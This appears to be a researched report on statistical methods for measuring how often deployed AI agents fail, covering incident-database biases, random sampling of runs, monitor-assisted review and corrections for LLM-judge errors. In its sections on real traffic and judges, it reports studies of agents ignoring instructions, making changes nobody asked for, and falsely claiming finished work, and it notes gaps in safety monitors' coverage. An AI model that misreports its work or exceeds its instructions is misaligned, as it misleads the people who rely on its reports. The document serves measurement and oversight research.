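The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum and Ball's organisation, generally uses three or more lists, according to its *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*. With three lists, an analyst can estimate the dependence between each pair. But the usual models still assume that this dependence is the same for incidents on the third list as for incidents missing from it. In the invented example, adding a third list with the same inclusion probabilities raises the estimate from 298 to about 690, which is still only about a third of the true total.

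No one can tell from the data whether such an assumption is right. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, point out that models can fit the lists equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals. They advise giving no estimate when nobody can find a suitable assumption.

*Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) proposes assuming that the dependence between the lists is limited rather than absent, which gives a wider range for the total. The odds ratio is one measure of dependence, and it equals 1 when the lists are independent. In the invented example, allowing any odds ratio from 1 to 10 gives a total between 298 and about 615. This range still excludes the true total, because the true odds ratio is 49.

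Capture–recapture has worked better on the logs of a single system. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) replayed recorded agent sessions while cutting off the programs that deliver the logs. It then used two activity logs and a record of the system's final state to estimate the total number of actions, including those no log had captured. The estimate's 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs (97%). The study excluded another 23 runs for technical problems, and counting all of those as misses would lower the rate to 90%.

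With the two activity logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outage had damaged both logs. The final-state record helped because its gaps were different. It missed actions that the agent later undid or overwrote. For incidents, a news database and an insurer's claims files might complement each other in the same way, but two news databases would not.

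The analyst would still have to match the insurer's confidential claims to the news stories, and the two rarely share an identifier. In one of Theodoro's simulations, matching records by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier cut the share of intervals containing the true number from 95% to 40%.

A wrong estimate may also look as precise as a right one. In another simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final-state record couldn't show. Only 19% of the intervals then contained the true number, though they were barely wider than before. The successful result comes from one experimental set-up and concerns missing actions rather than failures.

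### Bounds on what is missing

Another approach is to assume nothing about what the missing failures are like and calculate the upper and lower bounds of the possible answers. The economist Charles Manski developed such bounds for other kinds of incomplete data. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest applying them to incident databases and note that the range between them widens as the share of unreported failures grows.

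Suppose a share *p* of recorded failures destroyed data, and a share *u* of all failures went unrecorded. The share of all failures that destroyed data is then between *p*(1 − *u*), if none of the unrecorded failures did, and *p*(1 − *u*) + *u*, if all of them did. The width of this range is *u*. The total number of failures is the recorded number divided by 1 − *u*. The table applies these formulas to 100 recorded failures, 60 of which destroyed data.

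| Unreported share | Possible share that destroyed data | Total failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% to 64% | 111 |
| 50% | 30% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% | 6% to 96% | 1,000 |
| 99% | 0.6% to 99.6% | 10,000 |

If 100 failures were reported and an analyst knows only that between 50% and 99% of all failures went unreported, the total could be anywhere from 200 to 10,000. Almost any share of those failures could have destroyed data.

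The unreported share for agents is probably near the bottom of the table or beyond it. The technology chiefs in IBM's survey reported over 200 times as many agent incidents in one year as the whole Registry contains, although the definitions differ.

Bounds are more useful when the gaps in the data are smaller. Kumar and colleagues' range of 27% to 42% for realised harm is one such bound, but it covers doubtful labels within the Registry, not events missing from it.

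Even a very incomplete record sets a minimum for the failure rate. If a vendor states that its agent fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs, but outsiders confirm 50 failures in a million runs, the true rate is at least 1 in 20,000 and the vendor's claim is false. The record can't set a useful maximum, so it can't confirm that an agent is reliable.

### Comparing trends instead of levels

An analyst who can't estimate the failure rate may still be able to tell whether it is rising. Expected reports equal exposure × failure rate × inclusion probability, so dividing one year's figures by the previous year's gives

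growth in reports / growth in runs = change in failure rate × change in inclusion probability

If the inclusion probability stays the same, the failure rate changes by the same factor as the number of reports per run. For example, if reports triple while runs double, the failure rate has risen by half, whether people report one failure in a hundred or one in a million. But if failures also became twice as likely to be reported, the failure rate has fallen by a quarter.

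Mengesha and colleagues build their method on this idea. An analyst first writes a precise question that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event counts as harm, and the period covered. For an agent, the question might be how many of the claims that insurers' agents settle without human review lead to a wrong payment each year. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods.

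Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence for each estimate into four tiers. The best is direct measurement, such as mandatory crash reports, followed by estimates pieced together from partial sources and then ranges supplied by experts. The fourth is to give no estimate, which they recommend when the experts can't agree or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The weaker of the two estimates determines confidence in the result.

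The two trends then place the question in one of four categories.

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

If the evidence can't establish the direction of either trend, the question is unclassifiable. The categories don't measure the size of the problem, so a problem can be "mitigating" while the number of people harmed is large and growing, provided use is growing faster.

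The main example is US chatbot conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, where the growth in harm from 2024 to 2025 depends heavily on what one counts.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Harms described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000-fold or more |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 10-fold |
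| Individual harms in the OECD monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 4 | 4-fold |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

Nearly all of the 5,000-fold growth comes from two entries that each cover many cases. One is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas. The count therefore depends mainly on whether somebody published a large number that year. Mengesha and colleagues use the count only as a minimum, and it hardly affects their result.

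The main estimates by Mengesha and colleagues also depend on OpenAI. The company reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that percentage to every chatbot throughout both years, so the threefold growth they estimate in such conversations comes entirely from growth in the number of users. They assumed, based on OpenAI's results for its own models on difficult conversations, that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The apparent fall in harm per conversation therefore reflects new models at one company, and neither incident database contributes to it.

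The case has a 59% probability of being classified as "mitigating", 32% as "unclassifiable" and 10% as "escalating". These figures assume that the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, which is a rough judgement. If they could be wrong by a factor of four, the same formulas give about 31% for "mitigating" and 57% for "unclassifiable".

The method gives a clearer answer for self-driving cars, because US law requires companies to report certain crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4, so the method assigns "mitigating" a probability of 91%. Mengesha and colleagues abstained from judging AI-enabled cyberattacks, wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes.

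### Is the reporting of agent failures stable?

Most reports of agent failures are voluntary. Kumar and colleagues say that media attention, regulation, product adoption and researchers' tools can change how likely a failure is to be reported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that companies may change their criteria for detecting and reporting incidents.

The average inclusion probability can also change even when the probability for each kind of agent stays the same. Suppose people report 1 in 200 failures of coding agents and 1 in 5,000 failures of claims agents, and there are 10,000 failures a year. If coding agents' share of the failures drops from 80% to 40%, expected reports fall from about 40 to 21, though the number of failures hasn't changed. Agent use is spreading quickly from engineering to fields such as law, so a trend for all agents combined is hard to interpret, and it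 is safer to use a trend for one kind of agent.

Incident counts for recent months are too low because some reports arrive late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. Analysts can correct for a known delay. If 60% of incidents usually appear within three months, 30 reports after three months suggest an eventual total of about 50. The correction fails if the delays change.

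Abraham and colleagues also tested whether the database follows real events over time. They compared its monthly count of self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025 with the collisions that companies must report to California. If the database included a steady fraction of collisions, the two counts should rise and fall together. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and it rose only to 0.20 when they allowed for delays of up to six months. They also used each source separately to assign every month to a phase, such as rapid expansion. The two sources gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

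This doesn't prove that the inclusion probability changed. The database never had more than four of these incidents in a month, so chance alone would weaken the correlation. It also included incidents that occurred outside California or involved Teslas under human supervision. But an analyst who relied on the database would have missed most of the changes in the official record, and records for any single kind of agent are likely to be just as sparse. Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical adjustment isn't enough and that experts who know the technology must interpret the counts.

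### Which questions can a corrected record answer?

The existing record can show which of two agents has the higher failure rate, but only when the gap in reports per run is too large for differences in reporting to explain. For the invented coding and claims agents, whose inclusion probabilities differ by a factor of 25, a fivefold difference in reports gave the wrong ranking, but a 100-fold difference would have given the right one.

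The same test applies to changes over time. Suppose reports per run for one kind of agent fall by 90% in a year, and an analyst is confident that the chance of reporting a failure fell by no more than half. The analyst can then conclude that the failure rate fell by at least 80%. A 20% change in reports per run would be almost no evidence of a change in the failure rate, because a new monitoring tool or a few weeks of press attention could easily produce it.

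These comparisons require the number of runs, which incident lists don't contain and vendors seldom publish. Without that number, the record can still show that a kind of failure occurs and give a minimum number of cases. It can't show what share of runs fail, because none of these corrections can determine from the reports alone how likely a failure is to enter the record.

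## How would one draw a random sample of agent runs?

With a random sample, researchers set each run's chance of being selected, so they don't need to know how likely a failure is to be reported. They select runs whether or not anyone has complained about them, check each one for failure, and use the chances of selection to estimate how many runs failed overall.

### Question, unit and frame

Researchers have to specify the agents, the period and what counts as a failure. For example, they might ask how often agents handling claims for British insurers from January to March wrongly paid or refused a claim. They also need to decide how long to wait before judging a run, because they may not learn of a wrong refusal until the customer appeals two months later.

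The choice of unit can change the measured failure rate many times over. If an agent fails in 1% of runs and each session consists of 20 independent runs, about 18% of sessions contain a failure. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding agent that Meta's engineers use and found misbehaviour, such as ignoring instructions or getting stuck in a loop, in 29% of recorded sessions. In a separate test, a monitor checked sessions every five steps and detected misbehaviour in 18.6% of the checks.

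The run is usually the best unit for a failure rate, because it corresponds to one task that somebody wanted done. Sessions are more practical when a log doesn't show where one task ends and the next begins. Deployments are the right unit for finding out how many firms have an unreliable agent.

The sampling frame for runs is a complete log, including runs that crashed or that the user abandoned. Since many firms delete logs within weeks, selecting runs as they happen is safer. Software can draw a random number when each run starts and keep the full record of, say, 1 run in 1,000. Neither the outcome nor the length of a run can then affect whether it is selected. Picking from the runs in progress at noon would favour long ones, since a two-hour run is 120 times as likely to be in progress as a one-minute run.

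### Sampling firms, then deployments, then runs

Researchers can sample agent runs in stages, since nobody has a list of all the runs in a country. They draw firms from a business register, ask only those firms to list their deployments, draw some of the deployments, and then draw runs from the logs of each. A run's inclusion probability is the product of the chances of selection at each stage. If researchers select 1 in 50 firms, 1 in 4 of each selected firm's deployments, and 1 in 1,000 of each selected deployment's runs, each run has a 1 in 200,000 chance of selection.

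When a few large firms account for most runs, researchers can sample more efficiently by making each firm's chance of selection proportional to its number of runs, rather than equal for all firms, and then reviewing the same number of runs at each selected firm. Suppose a firm with 1,000,000 runs has a 50% chance of selection, a firm with 10,000 runs has a 0.5% chance, and reviewers read 100 runs at each selected firm. Every run at either firm then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being reviewed. If the number of runs isn't known in advance, researchers can use spending on AI models as a rough guide, provided they record the selection chances they actually used.

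Researchers can also divide the runs into strata, groups that they sample separately. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI products, recommends choosing the strata with an expert in the field, for example by type of transaction or by region. The testers then determine each stratum's share of the real work and select cases at random within it.

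It is sensible to stratify agent runs by sector and by consequence of error. Stratifying by sector ensures that the sample includes both hospitals and insurers. Stratifying by consequence matters because the riskiest actions are rare. Anthropic classified 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, so a simple random sample of 5,000 calls would include only about 40 of them. Drawing half of the sample from irreversible calls would raise that number to 2,500. Researchers would need to identify those calls before reviewing them, perhaps by checking whether the agent had permission to send payments or delete records.

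### Weighting each run

Oversampling risky runs distorts the raw results, but weighting removes the distortion. The standard method is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which two American statisticians published in 1952:

estimated failures = sum, over the failed runs in the sample, of 1 / inclusion probability

Each sampled run gets a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. A failed run with a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100 failures, and one with a 1 in 5,000 chance counts as 5,000. Dividing the sum of the failed runs' weights by the total number of runs gives an estimate of the failure rate. If nobody knows the total, researchers can estimate it by adding up the weights of all sampled runs, whether they failed or not.

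The estimator is right on average because a failed run with inclusion probability *π* enters the sample a fraction *π* of the time and counts 1/*π* times when it does, so on average it counts once. This holds whatever kinds of run tend to fail, provided every run has a known, nonzero chance of being sampled. A single estimate can still be far off, particularly when a few failures have very large weights.

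### Using a monitor to choose which runs to read

Reading runs takes a lot of time, so researchers may want to use an automated monitor to help choose which ones to read. In a two-phase sample, the monitor first scans every run, and people then review random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged runs. The following example uses invented figures.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
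| Runs | 200,000 | 9,800,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Runs reviewed | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Inclusion probability | 1 in 100 | 1 in 4,900 | |
| Failures found | 100 | 4 | 104 |
| Estimated failures | 10,000 | 19,600 | 29,600 |

The 104 failures are 2.6% of the reviewed runs, but half of the reviewed runs were flagged, compared with 2% of all runs. Weighting to correct for this gives an estimate of 29,600 failures, or about 0.30% of all runs. Counting only the failures among flagged runs would give a rate of 0.10%.

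About two-thirds of the failures are in runs the monitor did not flag. A flagged run is 25 times as likely to have failed as an unflagged one, but there are 49 times as many unflagged runs.

Most of the uncertainty is there too. If *N* is the number of runs in a group, *n* the number reviewed and *p* the share of those that failed, then

standard error of the group's estimated failures = *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

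This gives standard errors of about 1,000 failures for the flagged runs and 9,800 for the unflagged ones. The combined standard error, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, is still about 9,800 because the unflagged runs contribute 99% of the variance. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 10,300 to 48,900 failures, or roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of runs. This formula is approximate with only four unflagged failures, and an exact calculation for the unflagged runs moves the interval to about 0.15% to 0.6%. Both intervals assume that reviewers judge every run correctly.

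Any further reviews should therefore be of unflagged runs. The next table shows the margin of error for different numbers of reviews, assuming the same failure rates.

| Flagged runs reviewed | Unflagged runs reviewed | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | ±0.19 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | ±0.19 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | ±0.10 |
| 360 | 3,640 | ±0.15 |

Reviewing an extra 6,000 flagged runs barely reduces the margin, while reviewing an extra 6,000 unflagged runs nearly halves it. The last row shows the best way to divide 4,000 reviews, with each group's share proportional to *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Researchers would need a small pilot to get rough values of *p*. A simple random sample of 4,000 runs that ignored the flags would have a margin of ±0.17 points, which is still smaller than the equal split's. Reviewing many flagged runs is still useful for studying failures rather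 than counting them.

A better monitor would help much more. If it flagged 90% of the failures without flagging more runs, the best division of 4,000 reviews would give a margin of about ±0.07 points. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) studies a similar design, in which a language model scores everything and people review a sample. Varying the rate of human review across strata saves the most work when, among other things, the model predicts people's ratings well in some and poorly in others.

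Signals from real use can be weak. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as other conversations to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. If 5% of conversations were flagged this way, they would include only about 10% of the conversations with violations.

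If people read only flagged runs, the unflagged runs have an inclusion probability of zero, and weighting the runs that were read cannot make up for their absence. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 internal transcripts a week, and that people read about 50 of those and none of the unflagged ones.

### How many runs does a rare failure need?

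When reviewers find no failures in a random sample of *n* runs, they can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So *n* runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing with that confidence that an agent fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

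The agent also has to fail much less often than the limit to be likely to pass. An agent that fails once in 30,000 runs on average has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure, while one that fails once in 300,000 has a 90% chance. If reviewers find a single failure, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

Estimating the rate of a rare failure takes far more runs than setting an upper limit on it, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures found. Estimating the rate to within 20% of its true value requires about 100 failures. If 1 run in 10,000 fails, finding that many means reviewing about a million runs.

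OpenAI used the same reasoning for a sample of 100,000 chatbot replies, noting that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once. But people may not recognise a new kind of failure from a single case. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, they could rule out new kinds with a rate above about 1 in 35,000. If they had allowed for only one new kind and assumed that a single appearance was enough to detect it, the limit would have been about 1 in 230,000.

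Even a sample of that size can miss the worst failures. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the bias, as with the strata and weights described above.

### Why 2,000 runs can be worth 336

Runs from the same firm tend to succeed or fail together because they share instructions, tools and data. Tang and colleagues found evidence of this in the coding sessions they studied. When two consecutive sessions in a project both had failures, malformed commands recurred in the second about four times as often as expected by chance, and faulty code about 1.6 times as often.

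Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if runs from one firm are no more alike than runs from different firms, and 1 if all of a firm's runs have the same result. If reviewers read *m* runs from each firm, then

equivalent number of independent runs = runs reviewed / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

| Firms | Runs from each | Runs reviewed | Equivalent independent runs, if *ρ* = 0.05 |
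|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 336 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 393 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,379 |

Reading ten times as many runs at the same 20 firms adds the equivalent of only 57 independent runs, and the total from those firms can never exceed the equivalent of 400 independent runs. Spreading 2,000 reviews over 200 firms is far more effective, though researchers would need access to ten times as many firms.

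The interval of 0.1% to 0.5% in the two-phase example does not account for clustering. It would be wider if the 10 million runs came from a few dozen firms sampled to represent a whole industry.

Clustering is especially a problem for rare failures because they may come from a few badly configured agents. If a fault affects 1 deployment in 50, a random sample of 20 deployments has a 67% chance of missing it, however many runs reviewers read from each. It would therefore be a serious mistake to treat 30,000 clean runs from those 20 deployments as independent.

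### Firms that refuse and agents nobody listed

Many firms would probably decline to take part, and those with the most failures have the most reason to decline. Suppose the firms that agree account for 60% of all runs, and their agents fail 0.3% of the time. Without assumptions about the other firms, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to about 40%. If researchers assume that the refusing firms' failure rate is between half and five times that of the participating firms, the range narrows to 0.24% to 0.78%. That range is still wider than the sampling error in the two-phase example.

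Replacing firms that refuse with others that are willing keeps the sample size up but hides any bias the refusals cause. It is better to offer a random subset of the refusing firms more acceptable terms, such as letting a firm's own auditors review the runs. If 80 firms refuse, and researchers then persuade all 20 firms in a random subset to take part, each of the 20 represents four of the 80.

A firm's list of deployments omits agents the firm doesn't know about, so their runs can't be selected. Auditors could estimate this gap by scanning a random sample of the firm's computers. If a quarter of the agents they found were missing from the list, the list would cover about three-quarters of the agents that such a scan can detect. The scan would miss some agents too, just as scans in Canale and Soulis's test usually missed the agent that ran only occasionally.

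### When the agent changes during the study

An agent's failure rate can change while researchers are still collecting runs. In the coding sessions Tang and colleagues studied, the rate fell by an average of about 0.8 failure episodes per 100 turns each month from February 2025 to April 2026. Sessions in code editors had more episodes than those on the command line, so a shift toward the command line may account for part of the fall.

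Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, tracked Zara, an agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recordings in 14 batches and noted critical failures, such as lost data, a dropped session or video badly out of sync with the audio. The estimated share of interviews with a critical failure rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by 10 August.

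The firm's recorded updates didn't account for all of the movement. A general score for the agent's technical performance jumped most in late May, seven weeks after the last recorded update. The firm may have changed a setting without logging it, its supplier may have altered the model without renaming it, or the mix of candidates may have shifted. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without new reviews, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest recorded one had occurred. The five-week estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 1 to 21 weeks.

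Researchers should sample throughout the study and record the date and model version of each run. They should also report each period separately, because an average over the whole study may not describe the current agent. For example, if an agent fails in 4% of runs for eight weeks and in 1% for the next four, the average over the 12 weeks is 3% when weekly use is constant, but a firm deciding whether to keep using the agent needs the more recent rate of 1%.

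### Random samples of real traffic

Nobody appears to have published a failure rate from a random sample of agent runs across many companies. The closest studies each cover a single company's traffic.

| Study | Sample | Random? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | About 42,800 coding sessions at Meta | Yes | Misbehaviour in 29.2% |
| Zhang and Esposito | 2,611 interviews by one agent | Unclear | Critical failures in 2.5% to 6.3% |
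| Williams and colleagues | About 700,000 ChatGPT conversations | Yes, from a restricted frame | False claims of finished work in 0.26% of replies |
| Anthropic | 998,481 tool calls | Yes | No failure rate |

The Meta study is closest to the design described here. Nanda and colleagues drew sessions at random from five consecutive weeks of use, and a language model classified each one. The agent didn't follow instructions in 16% of sessions, repeatedly misused its tools in 14%, made changes nobody had asked for in 7%, and got stuck in a loop in 5%. Some sessions had more than one problem. If the sessions were independent, sampling error would be only about ±0.4 percentage points.

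But 29% isn't the share of tasks that failed. The study counts an agent that gets stuck in a loop as misbehaving, even if it then gets out and finishes the job. The study could also miss failed tasks, because Nanda and colleagues chose their categories by reading sessions that users had marked with a "dislike". An agent that wrote plausible but wrong code might not fit any of those categories. The language model's mistakes add further error. Since all the sessions come from one firm, we can't tell from them how much the rate varies between firms.

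A random sample also doesn't guarantee fair comparisons within it. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13% of sessions, compared with 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but engineers may have given the two models different tasks. In a separate 15-day trial, Nanda and colleagues randomly divided live traffic between agents with and without an automatic correction system. The rate of failed tool calls was 5.07% with the system and 5.29% without it, and the system probably caused the difference because the traffic was assigned randomly.

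Zhang and Esposito had people judge the runs, but it is unclear whether the firm picked the recordings at random from the 32,000 to 91,000 interviews that Zara conducted each week. They have to assume that the mix of interviews was comparable across batches. Some critical failures may also have been recording faults, because when a candidate reconnected, a second recording could overwrite the first.

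The ChatGPT study has a far larger sample than the Meta study but mostly leaves out agents. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, the API, Codex, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A language model judged that 259 of every 100,000 remaining replies by GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have completed a task or answered a question, and that 207 misstated or invented the results of using a tool.

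The study also provides a rare measurement of the error that a poor sampling frame introduces. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 answer conversations that users had held with earlier models, then compared how often each model misbehaved with its rate in real use. The estimates were off by an average factor of 1.75 when the conversations came from recent ChatGPT use, and 2.44 when they came from a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Older public data therefore gave a usable rough estimate for a chatbot, but this may not hold for agents, whose results depend on files and systems outside the conversation.

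OpenAI has also sampled agent sessions. Williams and colleagues used a uniform sample of about 120,000 Codex sessions by the company's own employees, limited to sessions for which they had the complete code. They used it mainly to test whether simulated tools could stand in for real ones. They compared rates of misaligned behaviour and did not measure how often Codex failed at its tasks.

Careful statistical analysis can't make a set of test cases representative of deployed use. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 agents on 750 medical-audit cases, such as deciding whether a patient's kidneys were injured after a scan. The agent using GPT-5.4 reached the right verdict in 72.8% of cases, with a margin of error of about ±3 points. That margin is valid for a hospital only if the 750 cases resemble a random sample of the hospital's own cases. With 75,000 test cases,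 the margin would shrink to about ±0.3 points, but the test cases could still be easier or harder than the hospital's.

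## How does one correct for mistakes in judging which runs failed?

Even a random sample gives the wrong failure rate if the checker misjudges runs. In large samples, the checker is usually a language model (an "LLM judge"). According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most such evaluations treat the judge's verdicts as correct or adjust them by rules of thumb.

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of failed runs that the judge flags as failures, and specificity is the share of successful runs that it leaves unflagged. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity misses one failure in ten and wrongly flags one successful run in fifty.

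### Why false alarms dominate when failures are rare

Suppose this judge checks 100,000 runs of an insurer's claims agent, which fails 1% of the time.

| | Failed runs | Successful runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 1,980 | 2,880 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 97,020 | 97,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The judge puts the failure rate at 2.88%, almost three times the true rate, and 69% of the runs it flags as failures actually succeeded. It is much more likely to misjudge a failed run than a successful one, but there are 99 times as many successful runs, so it wrongly flags more successes than it misses failures. Judging more runs would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

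If the agent failed in 20% of runs, the same judge would report 19.6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true failure rate at which the two kinds of mistake cancel out, which is about 17% for this judge. The judge reports too many failures when the true rate is below that and too few when it is above. A judge that works well on a difficult benchmark can therefore greatly overstate how often a reliable agent fails in daily use.

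False alarms also make improvements look smaller. If the insurer halved its agent's true failure rate to 0.5%, the reported rate would fall only from 2.88% to 2.44%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Medical researchers have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

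For the claims agent, this gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88, or 1%. But small changes in the assumed specificity change the result a lot.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 97% | −0.14% |
| 97.5% | 0.43% |
| 98% (true value) | 1.00% |
| 98.5% | 1.56% |
| 99% | 2.11% |

An error of half a percentage point in the specificity changes the estimate by more than 50%, and an error of one point can make it negative. Sensitivity matters much less here. Assuming it is 80% instead of 90% would give a corrected rate of 1.13%.

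People would have to check about 3,000 successful runs to estimate the judge's specificity to within half a percentage point. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity as well as the sampling error. In simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 that people had also labelled, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the judge's uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except when the true rate was one of a few values.

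### How accurate are judges of agent runs?

The correction fails if a judge flags failed and successful runs equally often, because the denominator is then zero. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, found such a case by planting faults in correct runs at a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with four types of fault. None of those faults had changed the reply, so the judge saw the same text as in the original, correct runs and flagged those just as often. When the judge saw every step and was told to check each one, it separated the faulty runs from the correct ones perfectly.

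Other judges do better than chance but are too inaccurate to measure rare failures. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had graduate students label 931 runs by agents that operate phones, about half of which had failed. The best judge matched the final labels in 90.9% of runs. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both about 91%, it would report a failure rate of about 10% for an agent that fails in 1% of runs. Some judge models tended to reject successful runs and others to accept failed ones, so replacing the judge could change the measured failure rate even if the agent stayed the same.

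Judges do especially badly when an agent wrongly claims success. Advani tested five judge models with five kinds of prompt on customer-service runs. None scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks left out of its training data.

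The study of 20,574 coding sessions by Tang and colleagues shows how much a failure count can depend on how failures are judged. Their second check kept only 53.9% of the failure episodes proposed in the first pass, so without it they would have reported 85% more episodes. In 36% of the rejected episodes, the first pass had labeled an action as never taken when it may only have been missing from the chat log. Two experts then read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

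The judge's accuracy also varied with the question. On 100 episodes, it matched the experts' agreed answer 96% of the time on whether the problem was resolved, but only 64% of the time on how severe the damage was. The experts agreed with each other on severity in 71% of cases. This makes the count of the most serious episodes very uncertain. If the judge wrongly classed 1 in 1,000 of the less serious episodes as having caused damage that was hard to reverse, it would produce about 16 false cases, more than the 11 cases it reported in total.

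### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. A judge labels a large number of runs, people label a random subset of them, and the difference between the two sets of labels in the subset is used to remove the judge's bias:

estimated failure rate = judge's rate in all runs − (judge's rate in the subset − people's rate in the subset)

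Suppose the judge flags 2.88% of a million runs as failures. In a random subset of 5,000, it flags 150 (3.0%), while people find 55 failures (1.1%). The judge's rate is 1.9 percentage points too high in the subset, so the estimate for all runs is 2.88% − 1.9%, or 0.98%. A bad judge makes this estimate less precise, but it is still right on average if the subset is random and people label it correctly.

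For rare failures, the basic version can be less precise than ignoring the judge altogether. A tuned version, called PPI++, gives the judge's labels a weight, *λ*:

estimated failure rate = people's rate in the subset + *λ* × (judge's rate in all runs − judge's rate in the subset)

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 uses only people's labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weight. For the claims agent it is about 0.31, almost the same as the share of flagged runs that really failed. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, assuming people label 3,000 random runs and the judge labels a practically unlimited number.

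| Method | Margin of error if 1% of runs fail (percentage points) | Margin of error if 20% fail (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels alone | ±0.36 | ±1.43 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.58 | ±0.75 |
| Prediction-powered, basic | ±0.51 | ±0.68 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | ±0.30 | ±0.66 |

With a 1% failure rate, only the tuned method improves on people's labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proves that the best weight never makes the estimate less precise than those labels alone. But analysts have to estimate that weight, which is harder when the subset contains only about 30 failures.

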